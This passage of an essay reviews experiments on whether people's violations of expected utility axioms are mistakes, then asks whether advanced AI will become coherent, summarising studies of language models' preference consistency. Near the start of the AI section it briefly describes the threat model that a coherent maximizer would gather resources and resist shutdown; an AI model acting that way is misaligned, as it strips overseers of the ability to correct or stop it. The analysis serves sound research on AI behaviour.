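Someone who hates to miss a large gain might choose Y over X, to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They might choose Z over Y, to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z, to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. Each choice has an understandable motive, but together they form a cycle. In a 1991 experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 21 of 100 people made this cycle of choices, with payoffs in pounds that were half these numbers.

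Herweg and colleagues therefore left out the absurd rules, set out the payoffs so that people could compare them draw by draw, and let all 237 subjects revise everything. They tested transitivity, dominance and two other axioms, including branch independence, which is close to the sure-thing principle. Under branch independence, if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff with another shared one should not change the choice. They counted a violation as intentional if the person kept it and finally rejected the axiom, and as a mistake if the person corrected it and finally wanted the axiom.

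About 70% of the violations in these two groups were intentional. The share was 73% for transitivity and 91% for branch independence, but only 45% for dominance. These clear cases made up a quarter of all the patterns in the data. In most of the rest, people had not violated the axiom.

This is the strongest evidence against treating violations as mistakes, but I think "intentional" is too strong a word. A person counted as an intentional violator if they preferred to make their own choices at the start and then left everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has little reason to let it choose for them. When Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had wanted the axiom at the start, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%. But at least some intentional violators were thinking about the task,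 since in 29% of the intentional cases people changed their minds about the axiom during the experiment.

Regret doesn't seem to explain the result either. When another 112 people saw the lotteries in a plain format that did not line up the payoffs, the intentional share for transitivity was 83%.

### Showing people both versions of a choice

Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, without stating any rules. They broke independence down into six simpler conditions, each requiring the same answer to two presentations of a choice. For instance, students saw a gamble in two stages and, on another screen, a one-stage gamble with the same overall odds. If they answered differently, they later saw both answers together and had to say whether it made sense to choose differently.

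Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and from 26.1% to 8.9% for the two-stage gambles. Mongin's defence of Allais's choices works only for someone who treats one-stage and two-stage lotteries as different, and few of these students still did so by the end of the second session. However, only 34% of the 237 ended with no inconsistencies of any kind, up from 4%.

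Circular choices fell even further, from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%. Part of this fall was automatic, because the experimenters asked people to rank the options in a cycle, and any ranking is transitive. The average number of cycles per person fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session but was 0.8 at the start of the second, so people could fix a cycle when they saw it but kept making new ones.

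One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment when the choice was part of a plan in which they had already turned down a safe option. They did this in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps they really cared about what they had given up, but Benjamin and colleagues tried a model of such a preference and it did not fit the students' choices.

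There is less evidence about framing problems that describe outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky in 1988, and James Druckman in 2001, showed people both descriptions at once. The share who chose the risky option fell between the shares among people who saw only one description. But neither study asked the same person to answer each version, so we can't learn from them how many individuals would have become consistent. In a 1991 experiment by Paul Miller and N. S. Fagley, the framing effect disappeared when people had to write down reasons for their choice. In later experiments by Winston Sieck and Frank Yates, it shrank but did not disappear.

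### Rejection, confusion or deference?

People might correct a violation just to please the experimenter. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording may have encouraged this, because the on-screen message used "but" to contrast a person's two choices. As a check, they also asked people to reconsider choices that were already consistent, and people changed those only 1.9% of the time. Among students who revised an inconsistency, 46% said they had made a mistake at first, and only about 1% said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted. Another 38% said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. It isn't obvious that those students had made a mistake, because the experiment may have given them a new preference instead of uncovering an old one.

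Deference is a more serious worry for the abstract rules. In the new experiment by Bayle and colleagues, 51% of people wanted to follow the opposite of independence of irrelevant alternatives and 78% wanted to follow the rule itself, so at least 29% wanted both. Some people evidently either agreed with whatever they were shown or did not understand it.

Confusion can also make people look as if they reject an axiom. Hardly anyone would defend choosing a lottery with worse odds all round, and 90% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects wanted to follow the dominance rule. Yet they left almost half of the conflicts between their choices and the rule unresolved. So leaving a violation of independence in place doesn't show that someone has thought about independence and rejected it. They may be tired, or may not see how the rule applies. Bayle and colleagues suggest that rules about mixtures of lotteries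 are harder to follow, which would explain why people so rarely corrected violations of independence and dominance.

I doubt, though, that confusion alone explains why people resist independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If people resisted independence only because they did not understand it, I would expect the better reasoners to choose it more often. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Osnabrück result, where people kept Allais's pattern more often than the pattern nobody defends.

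Violations of independence are probably a mixture of mistakes and real disagreement with the axiom, and no experiment has measured the proportions well. Inconsistent answers to two versions of the same choice look more like mistakes. When the Cornell students saw two such answers together, they made them consistent only 46% of the time, but over repeated rounds the inconsistencies fell by almost two thirds. Most circular choices are probably mistakes too, though the results of Herweg and colleagues make that less certain.

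### Transitive people who still violate expected utility theory

The difference between axioms matters because correcting every cycle would not turn someone into an expected utility maximizer. Savage's own first answers broke the sure-thing principle without being circular. Suppose Bob scores each lottery by taking the average of its expected payoff and its worst possible payoff. In Allais's original example, with prizes in millions of francs, he gets:

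| Option | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 139 | 0 | 69.5 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Bob chooses A over B and D over C, as Allais recommended, so no assignment of utilities fits his choices. But he gives every lottery a single score and always takes the one with the higher score, so his preferences are complete and contain no cycles. The trader who charged Ann a dollar for each swap around her cycle could not do the same to Bob. Someone who wants to show that Bob should change therefore needs a separate argument for independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people changed their choices to fit independence only about half as often as they changed them to fit transitivity.

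## What do the human findings imply for advanced AI?

The argument that advanced AI will be coherent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will accept some series of choices that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will avoid sure losses.
3. So advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

Many people who make this argument also think an expected utility maximizer would gather resources and resist shutdown in pursuit of its goal, which would be dangerous if its goal differed from ours. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in his writing on self-improving AI in 2007 and 2008. He tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the assumption that an agent has no vulnerabilities for others to exploit.

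Human behaviour is mainly evidence about whether capable agents avoid sure losses. It is much weaker evidence about whether violating expected utility theory leads to sure losses, because that depends on what an agent's preferences imply, regardless of who the agent is.

### Does every violation lead to a sure loss?

Ann loses a dollar on each swap because her preferences are circular. Bob scores each lottery by averaging its expected payoff and its worst payoff, so his preferences contain no cycle for a trader to exploit. But he can still lose money when a gamble plays out in two steps.

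Suppose Bob has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where a switch determines whether he gets 16 francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs. The switch starts at the certain 16 francs. Before the draw, he is in effect choosing between a 25% chance of 16 francs, which he scores at 2, and a 20% chance of 21 francs, which he scores at 2.1. So he pays a centime to flip the switch. If he reaches the second stage, he scores the certain 16 francs at 16 and the gamble at 8.4, so he pays another centime to flip it back. Whether or not he reaches the second stage, he ends up with less money than if he had left the switch alone.

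If Bob foresees this, he will keep his first centime. But suppose the switch starts at the gamble. Bob knows that he will flip it later, and he doesn't want that now, so he pays a centime to lock it. He has paid for something he could have had for free by leaving the switch alone. To avoid both losses, he has to make a plan before the draw and stick to it, even though he will want to change it at the second stage. A system that could commit to its plans would lose nothing by breaking independence in this way, though some people would call sticking to such a plan irrational.

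An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself more easily. Suppose Carol cannot compare a teaching job with a nursing job, and a dollar more or less in pay would not settle the matter. She might swap the teaching job for the nursing job, then swap that for the same teaching job at a dollar less. She would lose a dollar, though her preferences didn't require either swap. She can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she knows in advance which trades are coming, and her definite preferences are transitive, this rule never makes her choose against a preference. Her preferences are still incomplete, so she is not an expected utility maximizer.

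Critics of the coherence argument have used cases like Carol's to show that its first premise is false as stated. The continuity axiom also poses a problem for the premise. An agent violates this axiom if it would pay a penny to avoid any chance, however tiny, of some catastrophe. Nobody has shown that this behavior, though perhaps strange, leads to a sure loss.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raises a different objection. He points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A creature twitching on the ground, for example, could be maximizing a function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. So we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility, unless we also know something about its utility function.

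Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but replies that coherence depends on both what an agent wants and what it does. For example, a software assistant might agree to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade to one with morning classes for $7, and then take a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. Some utility function ranks this sequence above all others. But if the assistant just wants a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because the agents stop undermining their own goals.

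### Why have these pressures not made people coherent?

Grace describes three ways the pressure to avoid losses could make an agent more coherent: the agent might reform its own preferences, its designers or a selection process might reform them, or coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones. All three could have acted on humans. Yet Grace concedes that they have not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and gives the Allais paradox as an example of remaining incoherence. The coherence argument therefore identifies an incentive to become coherent, but its strength is unknown.

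The Allais paradox may make the pressure toward coherence look weaker than it is. Many people who choose as Allais recommended do not want to change their choices, and they rarely meet anyone who exploits those choices for money. Preference reversals are a better test, because when experimenters exploited them for money, people mostly stopped reversing within a few rounds.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, helps explain the difference. It gives conditions that an agent must roughly meet before this pressure changes it. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely loss must be big enough to deserve attention. The loss must also make the agent want to be coherent, since the agent could instead conclude that every trade was good and so losing the money was fine. Finally, the agent must be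 able to change its preferences.

People in the arbitrage experiments met all four conditions, but people seldom do in ordinary life. This supports the reply that human incoherence comes from limits that AI systems may not have, at least for violations that people regard as mistakes.

Slow evolution is one such limit. Grace notes that computers have done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so our slow progress towards coherence is weak evidence of how fast machines could become coherent. Evolution may even have favoured some apparent incoherence, for example because hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

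People also have little control over their own preferences, whereas developers can retrain a model. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model to show specific levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. But the model only chose between investment portfolios, and giving a model one consistent attitude to risk is much easier than making all its preferences consistent with each other.

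AI systems may also be exploited more than people are. Anyone who finds an inconsistency in a widely used model can try to exploit it in every copy, and can practise on the model beforehand. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone trading with a model could use its circular preferences to take money from the person it represents. That would give developers a strong reason to act, but they might block suspicious trades rather than make the model's preferences coherent.

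Machines would face other limits too, since acting exactly like an expected utility maximizer is computationally intractable for any agent with a sufficiently detailed model of the world. More intelligence may make coherence harder, because an agent that notices more distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has noted that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do.

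The effort of making an AI system coherent could also go toward other improvements. Making the system better at judging investments might save it more money than removing inconsistencies that nobody will exploit. An agent that satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory can still fall for a lie or give in to a threat.

Competition has not removed incoherence from companies either. Suppose one member of a three-person board ranks X above Y above Z, another ranks Y above Z above X, and the third ranks Z above X above Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, although each member's preferences are transitive. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the danger of exploitation is small or voting has other benefits. An AI system that combined the votes of several models could have the same problem.

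Even an AI that could redesign itself might have reasons to stay as it is. If Ann built a transitive successor, it would lack at least one of the preferences in her cycle. For example, it might prefer C to A and would then pay to trade A for C, which Ann thinks makes things worse because she prefers A.

So the threat of exploitation is a reason to expect advanced AI systems to be more coherent than they otherwise would be, especially in common situations where an inconsistency leads to large losses. But it is not a good reason to expect them to satisfy the axioms in every situation.

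### Are more capable language models more coherent?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, allow a direct test of whether coherence increases with capability. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They found that more capable models made more coherent choices, which a utility function could represent.

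These models only had to say which outcome they preferred. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and had them start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between Quora-style questions, and in another, between workplace tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations. The researchers measured how often the choices among three randomly selected tasks formed a cycle.

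On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. However, some models tended to choose the option in a particular position, such as first. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions. For the workplace tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

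Wang and colleagues prefer to include the biased models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That suits someone who wants to know whether a trader could exploit a model. But choosing an option by its position is a failure of invariance, so the apparent improvement in transitivity may partly be an improvement in invariance. The same ambiguity made it hard to tell whether preference reversals in people were cycles.

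In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new cases. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and made seven versions of each, ranked from least to most desirable. Models then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that prefers a statement to an alternative should also prefer an improved version of it, so against the same alternative it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The score is the share of comparisons in which this held across all seven versions.

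The average score was 59.5% across 16 model configurations. When models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time, so confusion about which version was better does not explain the failures. For six models, the researchers compared scores with and without reasoning, in which the model works through the question before answering:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
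|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning beat the larger GPT-5.4 without it, and the middle-sized Mini was the most coherent of the three both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 60%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. But reasoning helped substantially only in the GPT-5.4 family, and GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it.

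The scores are also hard to interpret. A model can fail a comparison by changing its answer once in 20 trials, so random noise lowers its score, and it can pass by giving the same answer to all seven versions. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, but only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable upward trend as the versions improved, the lowest share of any configuration. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the score but reduced the share of comparisons with this trend. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from models responding less to improvements between versions.

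This result is compatible with that of Wang and colleagues, because a model can have few cycles among a fixed set of tasks and still respond inconsistently when someone improves one of the options.

### Which axioms do language models violate?

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models that answered without reasoning first. The models chose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. No model preferred a portfolio with a lower return and more risk. The researchers presented each choice in both orders to cancel out position bias, and the models then scored between 0.857 and 1 for transitivity, where 1 means no cyclic preferences.

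They did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule the diner breaks by switching to steak when the soup runs out. Buchanan and Foster used a demanding version, in which adding a clearly inferior third portfolio must not change even the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Adding the third portfolio mostly changed how strongly a model favoured an option and seldom changed which option it favoured, so the violation would matter mainly in close decisions. Buchanan and Foster did not test the independence axiom itself.

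*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested the independence axiom, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. But the prompts for independence told the models to maximize their monetary gain. One question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Someone whose choices follow the Allais pattern would still pick the first option, so the test does not show whether models avoid that pattern.

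In another, more informative experiment, Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small model, a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, without telling it to maximize money. When it reasoned before choosing, it almost always chose the option with the higher expected payoff. An agent that always chose this way would never make Allais's choices. However, people may also ignore their preference for certainty when they treat a question as arithmetic, and a model that calculates expected payoffs for small sums may not do the same in decisions about health or a career.

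The models' prices for everyday goods were less consistent. People usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for it, which makes them miss some trades but does not expose them to a money pump. On average, the models Tak and colleagues tested named higher prices for buying items such as mugs and notebooks than for selling them. A trader could sell such a model a mug at its buying price and then buy it back for less. The models were small and the prices hypothetical, but this inconsistency would be easier to exploit than the human one.

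Some AI researchers use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance, rather than violations of the expected utility axioms. Variance is high when a model's answers to the same task differ between attempts. The rest of the error is bias, which is high when the model keeps going wrong in the same way. A model with circular preferences could have no variance, because it might make the same circular choices every time, while a model with a consistent ranking could have high variance if its answers were noisy. So even if this kind of incoherence rises with model size or task length, models don't necessarily violate the axioms more often.

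### Do these preferences guide what models do?

According to AI Impacts, coherence arguments apply only to agents with preferences that their choices might thwart. Consistent answers to questions about outcomes may not be enough for the arguments to apply. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they had said they preferred.

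The researchers first asked each model to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a utility function to the answers. These functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. The models then did four kinds of writing task, including essays and translations, in an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. Other models judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake.

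Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a less preferred one only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Urging the models to make an effort produced work that won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could have done better.

The models may have ignored the promised outcomes because these were obviously imaginary, though the outcomes did sometimes affect their work. When winning would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the drop may reflect that training rather than the models' own rankings.

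The choices that Wang and colleagues studied had more direct consequences, since the models had to start on the tasks they chose. But the coherence argument is mainly about agents that work towards an outcome over many steps, which is different from choosing a task. A model could give perfectly consistent rankings of outcomes in a questionnaire and still not act to bring about the ones it ranks highest.
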